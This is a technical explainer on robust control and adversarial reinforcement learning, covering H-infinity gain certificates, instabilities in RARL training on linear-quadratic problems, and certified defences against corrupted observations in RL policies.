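for every state and disturbance that are not both zero. We can think of $Px^2$ as energy stored in the state. At each step the stored energy may rise by less than the adversary's payment minus the running cost. When we add up the inequality over a run, every stored-energy term cancels except the first and the last, which leaves

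$$\sum_t (x_t^2 + u_t^2) \;\le\; \lambda^2 \sum_t w_t^2 + P x_0^2$$

For a run that starts at zero, this is the claim that the gain is at most $\lambda$.

For $K = -6.6$, $P = 65$ works. Moving everything to the left-hand side gives $-15.7x^2 + 5.27xw - 0.61w^2$, which is negative unless $x$ and $w$ are both zero, because $5.27^2 = 27.7$ is less than $4 \times 15.7 \times 0.61 = 38.3$. Any $P$ from 54.2 to 75.8 also works, but for $K = -4.6$ no $P$ does. The number 65 is a certificate because anyone who receives it can check it using only the system's coefficients and the limit.

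In larger linear systems, finding $P$ is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Zhang and colleagues also point to methods that estimate the gain from data when the coefficients are unknown, but the reliability of the result then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

### What the small-gain theorem adds

The ratio of two energies is useful mainly because of the *small-gain theorem*, a standard result in control theory. Suppose the model omits something that responds to the loop, such as a flexible joint or a lagging motor. This omitted part takes in the output (here $x$ and $u$) and returns a disturbance $w$. If its gain is $\delta$, and $\delta$ times the loop's gain is below 1, then the loop and the omitted part are stable together.

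The proof takes one more line after the energy inequality. The omitted part satisfies $\sum w_t^2 \le \delta^2 \sum (x_t^2+u_t^2)$, and substituting this gives

$$\sum_t (x_t^2+u_t^2) \;\le\; \frac{P x_0^2}{1-\lambda^2\delta^2}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on how long the system runs, so the total cost stays finite and the state must decay to zero.

The loop with $K = -6.6$ thus tolerates any unmodelled feedback with a gain below $1/1.37$, or 0.73, while the loop with $K = -4.6$ tolerates only gains below 0.52. The theorem doesn't require the feedback to be linear or constant over time. Zhang and colleagues note that $w$ can therefore also represent the error from treating a nonlinear system as linear.

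This guarantee implies a tolerance for error in the modelled growth factor. For $K = -6.6$, it covers every true growth factor from 1.97 to 3.43, even one that changes at each step. For $K = -4.6$, the range is 2.33 to 3.07. If the true factor is 3.1 instead of the modelled 2.7, the state is multiplied by 0.13 per step with $K = -6.6$ but grows by 3 per cent per step with $K = -4.6$.

The theorem can also be too cautious. If the growth factor is unknown but constant, $K = -6.6$ works up to 3.97. The small-gain bound stops at 3.43 because it treats errors in both directions alike, and this loop tolerates less error on the low side. Applying the theorem also requires establishing that the omitted part has a gain below 0.73, which takes measurements of the real machine.

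### Systems that are not linear

The energy argument carries over to nonlinear systems. Any function $V$ of the state that is never negative can replace $Px^2$, and if

$$V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) \;\le\; \lambda^2 w_t^2 - (x_t^2+u_t^2)$$

holds at every state and for every disturbance, the gain is at most $\lambda$. Control engineers call this a *dissipation inequality*. The difficulty lies in finding $V$. The exact solution of the game comes from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, the continuous-time relative of the robust Bellman equation, and a computer usually has to solve it on a grid of states.

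Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances*, put the practical limit at about six state variables, but a quadrotor has twelve. Neural networks can approximate the solution for larger systems, but Hu and colleagues caution that the accuracy of these approximations is hard to verify.

One method solves the game exactly for a small model, then applies the resulting worst-case disturbance during reinforcement learning. In a pursuit game with four state variables, the learned value network closely matched the exact solution. For a quadrotor, the game had to be solved over only some of the state variables, so the disturbance was the worst case for a simplified model.

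Morimoto and Doya (2000), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, brought H-infinity ideas into reinforcement learning, and they published a longer journal version in 2005. Their learner estimates a value function during training and uses it to calculate both the best action and the worst disturbance. On a pendulum near its upright position, where the system is almost linear, the learned policy matched the one that H-infinity theory gives. On the nonlinear task of swinging the pendulum up, the controller still worked under changes in weight and friction that made ordinary reinforcement learning fail. The match is good evidence that the method works in the linear case, but that evidence does not extend to the swing-up, and Zhang and colleagues note that the 2005 algorithms came without guarantees of convergence or stability.

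In *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies*, Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2021) avoid one weakness of adversarial training by computing the adversary instead of learning it. If the action enters the dynamics linearly and the reward splits into a state part and an action part, a formula gives the best action and the worst disturbance for any value function. They trained policies for two kinds of pendulum this way and ran them on the physical machines. When they changed the pendulum's masses, the robust version held up better than the non-robust one and the deep reinforcement learning baselines. However, the formula gives the exact worst case only with respect to the value network, which is an estimate fitted to sampled states.

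### Dissipation inequalities enforced on samples

Another group of methods trains a Lyapunov function, or something close to one, alongside the policy. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, state a theorem that resembles the dissipation inequality. In their version, a function $L$ has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(s') - L(s)\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\eta\|w\| - (\alpha+1)\,c\big]$$

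where $s'$ is the next state, $c$ the cost, and $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. The theorem's conclusion is that the loop is stable and has a gain of at most $\eta/(\alpha+1)$.

Averaging makes this condition much weaker than the version above, because small margins at many states can offset a large violation at a few. If $L$ falls by 1 at ninety-nine sampled states and rises by 50 at the hundredth, the average still falls by about 0.5.

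The average in the theorem is also taken over the states that the policy visits in an infinitely long run. Once the distribution of those states stops changing, any function of the state has the same average at one step as at the next, so the left-hand side is zero. With no disturbance, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the strict inequality can't hold. If we allow equality, it holds only when the long-run average cost is already zero, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove. With a disturbance, the condition only compares average cost with average disturbance and doesn't depend on $L$. In practice the algorithm averages over stored data from finite runs, where the condition can hold, but the theorem doesn't apply.

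Han and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. They trained policies on a simulated cart and pole, with disturbances no larger than 5 and control forces below 20. The policies recovered from sudden pushes of four to six times the maximum control force, while the same pushes almost always toppled the pole under the other methods. The policies also kept the pole up in most settings when pole length and cart mass varied.

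*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) adds a similar averaged inequality as a penalty for both the controller and the adversary, to stop the adversary from wrecking the system before the controller has learned anything. The method departs further from H-infinity control in two ways. First, the output in its inequality is the reward, which the robot should make large, whereas the output in H-infinity control is an error that should stay small. Second, it trains the Lyapunov network to match estimates of the *advantage*, the amount by which an action beats the policy's average. Advantages are often negative, but the paper's theorem requires a function that is never negative.

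As a heuristic, the penalty seems to help. Over 100 combinations of masses, their simulated hopping robot succeeded in 38 per cent of runs, against 20 per cent for RARL and 15 per cent for ordinary training. On a two-link pendulum the lead was smaller, 44 per cent against 41 for RARL. (Projecting each action onto a set that is known to stabilise the system would enforce an inequality at every state the controller meets, which a penalty does not.)

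*Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (2024) trains four-legged robots to withstand external disturbances. According to Lee and Lee, it does so by solving two separate constrained optimisation problems.

### Estimating the gain with one adversary

RDDPG, the method in Lee and Lee's 2025 paper, trains a controller and an adversary with a penalty on disturbance energy. During training, the penalty weight rises when the estimated net cost (control cost minus the penalty) is positive and falls when it is negative. The weight therefore settles near the value at which the net cost against this particular adversary is zero.

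If the adversary were the worst possible one, the disturbance penalty at which it breaks even would give the loop's gain. A weaker adversary breaks even at a lower penalty, which makes the loop look more robust than it is. Searching for a worst case has the same flaw here as it had for return, because any single disturbance gives only a lower bound on the gain and a certificate needs an upper bound.

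In the scalar system, computing the same ratio from random disturbances that are independent at each step gives misleading results. The ratio is 0.91 for $K = -4.6$ and 1.04 for $K = -6.6$, which ranks the two loops in the wrong order. Putting 0.91 into the small-gain theorem would suggest that the first loop tolerates feedback with a gain of up to 1.10, but its true limit is 0.52.

Lee and Lee evaluated their quadrotor controller in much this way. They flew it in simulated random winds, divided its cost by the squared strength of the disturbance, and reported the average over 500 runs as an "H-infinity norm". On one flight path this average fell from 247 to 59 as the maximum wind speed rose from 5 to 15 metres per second. A supremum could not fall, because winds of up to 15 metres per second include those of up to 5. Lee and Lee explain that weak winds make the denominator small.

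In flight tests with winds of up to 20 metres per second, the controller's average distance from its target was about 0.22 metres, against about 0.36 for the best of the other learned controllers. In the lightest winds, the other controller was more accurate, averaging about 0.12 metres against 0.17.

### The cost-to-disturbance ratio

In 2026 the same researchers replaced the price with a ratio. The method in Lee and Lee (2026), *Taming the Adversary*, called CoDRA, has the controller minimise and the adversary maximise

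$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t \|w_t\|^2\big]}$$

Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference. The adversary then gains from increasing the disturbance only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the disturbance energy, and there is no penalty weight on that energy to tune. The controller's update keeps the same direction as in ordinary adversarial training, so the change works entirely through the adversary.

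The ratio looks like the H-infinity gain, but the gain is defined for runs that start from a state of zero, where no disturbance means no cost. If a run starts anywhere else, the cost is positive even without a disturbance, so the ratio becomes arbitrarily large as the disturbance shrinks. In the scalar system with $K = -6.6$ and a start at $x = 1$, a disturbance of energy 0.01 gives a ratio near 5,000, although the loop's squared gain is only 1.88. Lee and Lee keep this effect from dominating training by starting their runs very close to zero and adding 1 to each denominator in the update. The adversary then no longer optimises exactly the ratio in the formula.

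CoDRA was tested on simulated pendulums that balance on a cart, with 20 training seeds per method. One test applied a constant sideways force to the pendulum, and another changed the masses of its parts. The table compares CoDRA's average cost (lower is better) with that of the best competing method in each test.

| Pendulum and test | CoDRA | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two links, no force | 0.08 | 0.91 (random force in training) |
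| Two links, force 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random force in training) |
| Two links, force 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Two links, force 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
| Two links, average over nine mass settings | 0.89 | 1.28 (random force in training) |
| Two links, lower half as heavy, upper twice as heavy | 6.17 | 1.65 (adversary replaces some actions) |
| One link, no force | 1.91 | 0.59 (RARL) |
| One link, force 6 | 34.14 | 28.48 (RARL) |
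| One link, worst mass setting | 16.67 | 11.78 (domain randomisation) |

On the two-link pendulum, CoDRA's advantage under moderate forces is large compared with the variation between seeds. At a force of 4, its pendulum fell in 8 per cent of runs and the others in at least 54 per cent. At a force of 6, which is outside the adversary's training range, it fell in 78 per cent of runs and its lead in cost was marginal. Its average lead over the mass settings is within the noise, and with the heavier upper link it did significantly worse than the best alternative.

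CoDRA had no advantage on the single pendulum. Lee and Lee suggest that the method helps most where an unrestrained adversary would do the most damage to training. The results fit this explanation, but they cover only two tasks.

These results don't measure a gain. The test forces are constant, and Lee and Lee point out that a sweep over them is not a worst-case evaluation. They describe the objective as motivated by H-infinity control and say it "does not constitute a formal" guarantee of that type. The ratio describes one policy against one adversary, with no supremum over disturbances. The small-gain theorem therefore can't be applied, and an engineer can't use the results to determine how much unmodelled feedback the pendulum can tolerate.

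### What discounting hides

Discounting would leave another gap even if the adversary were perfect. The H-infinity gain uses undiscounted sums over an infinite horizon, where an unstable loop has infinite cost. Lee and Lee establish the link between the gain and the game with a discount factor of 1, but their learning objectives discount future costs.

As in the rod example, discounting can hide instability. If a loop multiplies the state by $a$ at each step, its discounted quadratic cost is finite whenever $\gamma a^2 < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the cost is finite even if the state grows by 2 per cent a step, because $0.95 \times 1.02^2 \approx 0.988$. The total discounted cost is then about 86 times the cost of the first step, which is an ordinary number for a learner to minimise, but after 500 steps the state is about 20,000 times its initial size.

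Discounting has the same effect on the gain. Discounting both energies by $\gamma$ is mathematically equivalent to leaving them undiscounted and multiplying the system's dynamics by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ at every step, so a bound on the discounted gain holds for a more stable system but not necessarily for the real one. In the scalar example, $K = -56/15$ (about −3.733) makes the closed-loop state grow by exactly 2 per cent a step. The true gain is infinite, but the discounted gain at $\gamma = 0.95$ is 97. If the disturbance entered with a coefficient of 0.002 instead of 0.15, the discounted gain would be 1.29, below the limit of 1.44, and the loop would still be unstable.

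A discount factor closer to 1 narrows the gap but does not close it. At 0.99, the value in the CoDRA experiments, the cost stays finite even if the state grows by up to 0.5 per cent a step. The two-link pendulum in those experiments receives 50 commands a second, so its state could grow by nearly 29 per cent a second. Each run lasts at most four seconds, too short for a state growing at that rate to triple. Since every run starts within 0.01 of rest, the pendulum would still look upright at the end.

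## Can adversarial training make a system less stable?

A linear system has an exact H-infinity gain, so researchers can compare the results of adversarial training with a known answer. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2020 for RARL, in which the controller and the adversary take turns learning. They found that training can make a stable loop unstable, even when both players receive exact gradients.

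### Why a linear system is a fair test

In their setting, the next state depends linearly on the state, the action and the disturbance. The cost is quadratic, and the adversary is penalized for the energy it uses. Both equilibrium policies are then linear, so training only has to find two matrices, $K$ for the controller and $L$ for the adversary. Under standard conditions, every point where both gradients vanish is an equilibrium. If training fails here, the cause can't be the false stopping points that Kamalaruban and colleagues described, sampling noise, or a poorly chosen network.

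The test leaves out contacts, saturating motors and neural networks, and it assumes that the controller observes the whole state. It also penalizes the adversary's force, whereas Pinto and colleagues capped it in their RARL experiments.

The scalar system from the H-infinity discussion, with $w = -Lx$ as the adversary's policy, becomes

$$x_{t+1} = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)\,x_t$$

With the same price of 2.0736 per unit of disturbance energy, and so the same gain limit of 1.44, the net cost of a run that starts at $x = 1$ is

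$$C(K,L) = \frac{1 + K^2 - 2.0736\,L^2}{1 - (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)^2}$$

as long as the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. The equilibrium is $K \approx -5.50$ and $L \approx 0.88$.

### An adversary with no best reply

Suppose training starts at $K = -4.6$ with no disturbance ($L = 0$), which is reasonable because the undisturbed loop is stable. RARL then holds $K$ fixed and improves the adversary.

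| Adversary's $L$ | Factor on the state per step | Net cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.63 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 102.6 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 513 |

The loop becomes unstable at $L \approx 2.47$, and the net cost grows without bound as $L$ approaches that value. Because the loop's gain of 1.91 exceeds the limit, the adversary has no best response, and every gradient step moves it closer to instability. Smaller steps do not prevent this. Zhang and colleagues used a step size of $10^{-10}$, and the adversary still entered the unstable region.

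Ordinary training does better from the same start, because gradient methods without an adversary converge to the lowest-cost controller from any stabilising start if the steps are small enough. Here that controller is $K \approx -5.20$, and its gain of 1.24 is within the limit.

### A controller that comes to depend on its adversary

The second failure starts from $K = -6.6$, whose gain of 1.37 is also within the limit. The adversary now has a best reply, $L = -2.56$, and 100 gradient steps are enough to find it. RARL then holds this adversary fixed and improves the controller.

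| Controller's $K$ | Factor with the adversary | Factor without it | Net cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −6.6 | −0.65 | −0.27 | 54.1 |
| −5.0 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 12.5 |
| −4.0 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 4.6 |
| −3.6 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.7 |
| −3.0 | 0.97 | 1.35 | −53.7 |

The training score improves all the way down the table. By $K = -3.6$, however, the controller can no longer stabilise the system by itself, and the loop stays stable only because the adversary's push now opposes the growth of the state. If the updates continue, the controller and adversary together also become unstable, at $K \approx -2.92$.

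The penalty on disturbances causes this. With the adversary frozen, this penalty subtracts $13.6x^2$ from the cost, whatever the controller does. Once the controller's running cost falls below $13.6x^2$, a large and lasting state lowers the net cost, and the gradient leads towards instability.

In RARL with a capped force, the first failure cannot occur in this form, because no capped force can drive a stable linear loop to infinity. A failure similar to the second can occur, as with the walking robot that learned to lean into a predictable wind and could fall when the wind stopped.

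### The repair

Zhang and colleagues' *robust stability condition* requires the controller to keep the system stable without disturbances, and it requires a certain Riccati equation, a quadratic equation for the worst-case cost, to have a suitable solution. By the bounded real lemma, this is the same as keeping the gain below the limit. In the example, the condition allows $K$ from about −6.66 to −4.95. It is sufficient, and almost necessary, for the adversary to have a best reply.

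Their algorithm uses a double loop:

1. Hold $K$ fixed, start the adversary from a stabilising policy such as $L = 0$, and improve it until it reaches its best reply $L(K)$.
2. Take one small step with the controller against that reply.
3. Solve for the adversary again before the next controller step.

The first controller step is the same as in the failed run from $K = -6.6$. The runs differ after that because a controller that starts to exploit one adversary immediately faces a new one.

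Both loops use the *natural* policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how widely the state varies during the runs. For the controller, the step size $\eta$ has to satisfy

$$\eta \le \frac{1}{2\,\|R_u + B^\top \tilde P B\|}$$

Here $R_u$ is the weight on effort in the cost, and $B$ describes how the action enters the dynamics. $\tilde P$ is the worst-case cost, enlarged to account for the adversary's next push. At $K = -6.6$ the worst-case cost is 54.1 and $\tilde P$ is about 131, so the bound on the step size is 0.018. Two steps of that size move $K$ to −5.78 and then to −5.66. A step of 0.05 would move $K$ from −6.6 to −4.35, where the adversary has no best reply.

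Under the theorem, if training starts from a robustly stabilising controller with a step size within the bound for that controller, every later controller satisfies the condition and the sequence converges to the equilibrium. The guaranteed rate is slow, with the average squared length of the update direction shrinking in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ steps. Convergence is faster close to the equilibrium.

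The proof assumes that the inner loop finds the exact best reply. In simulations, schemes that needed less computation often worked from a robustly stabilising start, including one that took a single adversary step for each controller step and one that updated both players simultaneously. But in some cases, schemes with several adversary steps per round lost robust stability or failed to converge even from such a start. Zhang and colleagues leave open which starting conditions these schemes need.

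### Finding a start

The theorem is useful only to someone who already has a robustly stabilising controller. The proposed method for finding one starts with any stabilising controller, estimates how its gain changes with each entry of $K$, and repeatedly adjusts $K$ to lower the gain until it is under the limit.

With the step size that Zhang and colleagues used, the gain formula implies that $K$ takes about 55 steps to move from −4.6 past −4.95. From there, even the alternating scheme with one step per player converged quickly to the equilibrium. The study doesn't prove that this preparation always succeeds. The gain isn't a smooth function of $K$ everywhere, and the researchers rely on earlier reports that such methods work on most practical problems.

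Training without an adversary first works in the example because the resulting controller, $K = -5.20$, already meets the limit on the gain. Ordinary training doesn't constrain the gain, so this isn't guaranteed. With a limit of 1.1, the same controller would fail, although others, such as $K = -6$, would qualify.

### Why the iterates keep the bound

The double loop has no step that checks the gain or corrects the controller when it strays. The explanation comes from an earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019) call an algorithm *implicitly regularised* if every controller it produces stays within the robust set without being projected back onto it.

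This property is surprising because the worst-case cost does not by itself keep a method inside the robust set. In the ordinary quadratic problem, the cost rises to infinity at the edge of stability, so any method that keeps lowering it in small enough steps stays in the stable region. In the robust problem, the worst-case cost can stay finite right up to the edge of the robust set. In the example, it is 54.1 at the starting point of $K = -6.6$ and 48.4 at the edge, $K \approx -4.95$, just beyond which it is infinite. A method that only lowers the cost could therefore step from the start to the edge and over it.

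A controller's certificate is a positive $P$ that satisfies the energy inequality. The proof shows that after a natural gradient step within the step bound, the old controller's $P$ also satisfies the inequality for the new one, though possibly with equality, in which case a small adjustment to $P$ makes it strict. In the example, $P = 55$ certifies $K = -6.6$, $K = -5.78$ and every later controller on the way to $K = -5.50$.

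Zhang and colleagues prove the same for the Gauss-Newton method, which also uses curvature information. With its largest allowed step, the method moves from −6.6 to −5.78, −5.52 and then −5.496, which matches the equilibrium to three decimal places. But it needs quantities that simple sampling methods can't estimate directly.

The 2019 paper leaves open whether the plain policy gradient stays in the robust set. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, say that it may not, even with exact gradients. They attribute this to the plain gradient being sure to lower only a single overall score, so the cost from some starting states may rise, whereas the natural gradient lowers the worst-case cost from every starting state. The scalar example cannot show this difference because the two methods move in the same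 direction when there is only one state variable.

### The objection that real systems are not linear

In the published reviews of the study by Zhang and colleagues, one reviewer objected that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice and asked whether the method could work for systems that are only locally linear. Zhang and colleagues replied that a designer could train a robust controller for each local linear model and piece the controllers together, but that this would not guarantee global robustness. The same reviewer asked why anyone would need adversarial training if the system matrices are known, since classical methods then solve the problem. The researchers agreed, but argued that classical methods are harder to run without a model and scale less well, and said their aim was to see how this kind of training behaves.

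The objection is stronger against the theorem than against the two failures. The theorem guarantees stability only for linear systems, or for nonlinear ones close enough to linear for the small-gain theorem to cover the difference. The failures are counterexamples, and one simple system is enough to show that alternating training does not preserve stability in general. They do not show how often a walking robot would lose stability this way. The meta-reviewer took a similar view. Two of the four reviewers doubted that the work by Zhang and colleagues was novel enough, but the meta-reviewer judged it worth publishing because it exposed RARL's instabilities and addressed them in the linear case.

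### What has carried over

Results are most advanced in the model-free case. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues replace exact gradients with estimates, which they get by making small random changes to the adversary's matrix, simulating each version, and comparing the resulting costs. They prove that this method reaches the equilibrium with a finite number of samples for tasks of fixed length, even if the dynamics change over time.

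The 2019 argument was not enough for this because the adjustment that makes the energy inequality strict can be arbitrarily small, so a small error in the gradient could push the controller out of the robust set. The new proof gives a margin that holds throughout training. The number of samples the inner loop needs grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error in the adversary's cost, so making that error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many samples. The 2021 paper also reports that less demanding schemes, which take several adversary steps for each controller step or alternate single steps, can diverge in this setting even with infinitesimal step sizes.

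A related line of work drops the explicit adversary. *Risk-sensitive* control penalises the variability of the cost as well as its average. With $c_t$ the cost at step $t$, it minimises

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\exp\Big[\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Big]$$

For small $\beta$ this is approximately the mean cost plus $\beta/4$ times its variance, both per step. The 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses a known result that, with Gaussian noise, this cost is defined only for stabilising controllers with a gain below $1/\sqrt\beta$. Setting $\beta = 0.48$ therefore limits the gain to 1.44 in the scalar example. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is hard to estimate from samples without bias, so the 2021 paper solves the equivalent game instead. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses the same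 equivalence to study convergence when the algorithm learns a value function alongside the policy, again in the linear-quadratic case.

Real systems usually face random noise as well as some systematic mismatch. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) models both, using an adversary with limited average power for the mismatch. The problem reduces to the ordinary quadratic one without the adversary and to the H-infinity problem without the noise. In the scalar example, moving from the ordinary optimum ($K = -5.20$) to the equilibrium of the game ($K = -5.50$) raises the undisturbed cost by 2 per cent and lowers the gain from 1.24 to 1.08.

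These theorems all assume that the controller sees the full state, so they don't cover partly observed systems. When a reviewer raised this in 2020, the reply was that little theory existed even for the non-robust version of the problem. This gap is serious for robots, which have to estimate much of their state from noisy sensors.

For nonlinear systems, the evidence is experimental. Zhai and colleagues argue that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. They say the adversary can then bias the collected data and even make the policy less robust. The linear example has the same imbalance, since the adversary can win outright at $K = -4.6$.

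Lee and Lee (2025) restrain the adversary with an adjustable penalty on disturbances, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do so with a risk penalty. At $K = -4.6$, any disturbance penalty above 3.64 would give the adversary a best response again, but the resulting controller would only have to meet the looser gain limit for that penalty. The evidence that these changes help comes from simulated robots, where the true gain is unknown and no one can compare the trained policy with an exact answer.

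## What can be guaranteed when only the observations are corrupted?

More can be guaranteed when the system behaves as it did in training and only the controller's observations are wrong. Since 2021, researchers have certified the returns of neural network policies in this setting, on video games as well as small control problems, but only against small errors. When the dynamics of a nonlinear system may change, there is usually no exact answer to compare a trained policy with.

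Suppose the tilt sensor for the rod on a motor can be wrong by up to one degree at every step. With $k = 1.5$ and a sensor error $e$, a tilt of $x$ becomes $0.5x - 1.5e$ at the next step. A rod that starts within three degrees of upright then stays within three degrees, because $0.5 \times 3 + 1.5 = 3$, even if an attacker picks the errors. This guarantee depends on how strongly the policy reacts to a wrong reading and how the rod responds to a wrong push, which are both hard to bound when the policy is a neural network and the system is a simulator.

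### The state-adversarial process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem its standard form. (They are a different group from the Zhang, Hu and Başar of the linear-quadratic results.) In a *state-adversarial MDP*, an adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, which it picks from a set $B(s)$ of allowed readings. The policy acts on the false state and the system moves on from the true one:

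$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Their example is a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. In a robust MDP, by contrast, the policy sees the true state and the opponent changes the transition probabilities $p$.

If the policy is fixed, the robust MDP theory carries over almost unchanged. The worst-case value of each state satisfies

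$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

and the right-hand side is a contraction, so repeated updates converge to $V$. With finitely many states, an algorithm can therefore compute exactly how much harm false readings can do to a given policy.

The theory fails when we search for the best policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show this with three states, which we can picture as rooms in a ring. The controller either stays or moves to the next room. Moving out of room 1 earns a reward of 1, as does staying in room 2 or room 3, and everything else earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may report any room as any other.

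| Policy | Worst-case return from room 1 | From room 2 | From room 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best policy without an adversary (returns 100 from every room) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy that is perfect with accurate readings earns nothing, because the adversary can always trigger the wrong action. A policy that is best from every room would have to earn 100 from room 2. To do that, it would have to stay whatever the reading, since the adversary would exploit any reading that might make the controller move. But always staying earns nothing in room 1, where the coin toss earns 50. So no policy is best from every room, and no deterministic policy does as well as the coin toss in all three.

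With an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set, by contrast, one deterministic policy is best from every state, because the controller knows which state it is in and can optimise each state separately. When observations are corrupted, one reading may come from several true states, so the choice for that reading applies to all of them. The result for corrupted observations concerns policies that react only to the current reading. A controller that knew its first room could work out its position from its own moves and ignore the sensor.

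### Defences and the attacks that followed

Without an optimal policy to aim for, Zhang, Chen and colleagues bound the damage instead. The loss of return under the worst adversary is at most

$$\alpha \, \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max |R|$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two action distributions give to any set of actions. The bound is useless as a certificate for most policies. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound therefore says something only if no false reading shifts the action probabilities by more than about 0.005.

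It does suggest a training penalty. At each sampled state, the learner searches for the allowed reading that changes the action most and adds the size of that change to the loss. One version searches with noisy gradient steps, which may miss the worst reading. Another computes an upper bound on the change, so the penalty can't understate it. The researchers added the penalty to three common algorithms, PPO and DDPG for continuous actions and DQN, which picks the action with the highest estimated value from a discrete set.

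They also built stronger attacks. Earlier attacks used the value network from training (the *critic*) to find readings that led to low-value actions, and failed when the critic was poor. The *maximal action difference* attack searches for the reading that changes the action most, without using values. The *robust Sarsa* attack trains a new critic on the frozen policy and makes it insensitive to small changes in the action, so that its gradients give a reliable direction for the attack. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for PPO, with and without the penalty (the gradient-search version).

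| Simulated robot | Training | No attack | Old critic attack | Strongest of five attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,168 | 1,799 | 734 |
| Hopper | With penalty | 3,523 | 3,666 | 1,403 |
| Walker | Ordinary | 4,620 | 4,589 | 914 |
| Walker | With penalty | 4,912 | 5,019 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 5,495 | 884 |
| Humanoid | With penalty | 6,624 | 6,587 | 6,074 |

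The ordinarily trained walker seems immune to the old attack but loses four fifths of its return under a stronger one. The penalty helps on all three robots, but each figure in the last column is still only an upper bound on the worst-case return. Ordinary training on attacked observations, which earlier researchers had tried, did badly. With the critic attack applied on half of the training steps, the hopper's return fell to 174 even without an attack at test time.

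None of these attacks is planned over several steps. Shifting the action as far as possible now may do less harm than a small push that tips the robot over ten steps later. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker as well as the controller, with the false reading as the attacker's action. As in RARL, training alternates between the two, and the trained attacker may not be the worst possible one.

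Li and colleagues describe how attackers later adapted to both kinds of defence, so the returns above are best read as performance against the attacks that existed in 2020.

### Bounding the network's output

One way out of this cycle is to prove that no allowed reading can change the action. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, sends a range of inputs through the network instead of a single input. If a reading lies between 0.9 and 1.1, a unit that doubles it outputs between 1.8 and 2.2. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for every output.

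These ranges are always valid but often too wide. Suppose two units copy the reading and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two units as independent. *Convex relaxations* replace each nonlinear unit with linear upper and lower bounds and keep track of such dependencies, which gives tighter ranges but takes more computation.

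Li and colleagues describe CARRL, a method that applies these bounds while the controller runs. For each action, it computes the lowest value a DQN could assign under any allowed reading, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that this guarantees the network's estimate of the return, not the return itself.

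Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoid that problem by certifying actions. They count how often, during a run, the bounds prove that no allowed change to the observation would have changed the chosen action. In their Atari tests, the attacker could change every pixel in every frame by up to one grey level out of 255. The table covers DQN policies trained with the convex-relaxation penalty.

| Game | Return without attack | Return under a 50-step gradient attack | Share of actions certified |
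| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 1.000 |
| Bank Heist | 1,235 | 1,235 | 0.984 |
| Road Runner | 44,638 | 44,678 | 0.475 |

For Pong and Freeway, the bounds cover every action in the recorded runs, so an attacker could not have changed any move or the return. A third party can check this. Under attacks within the same limits, an ordinary DQN policy's score in Pong falls from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

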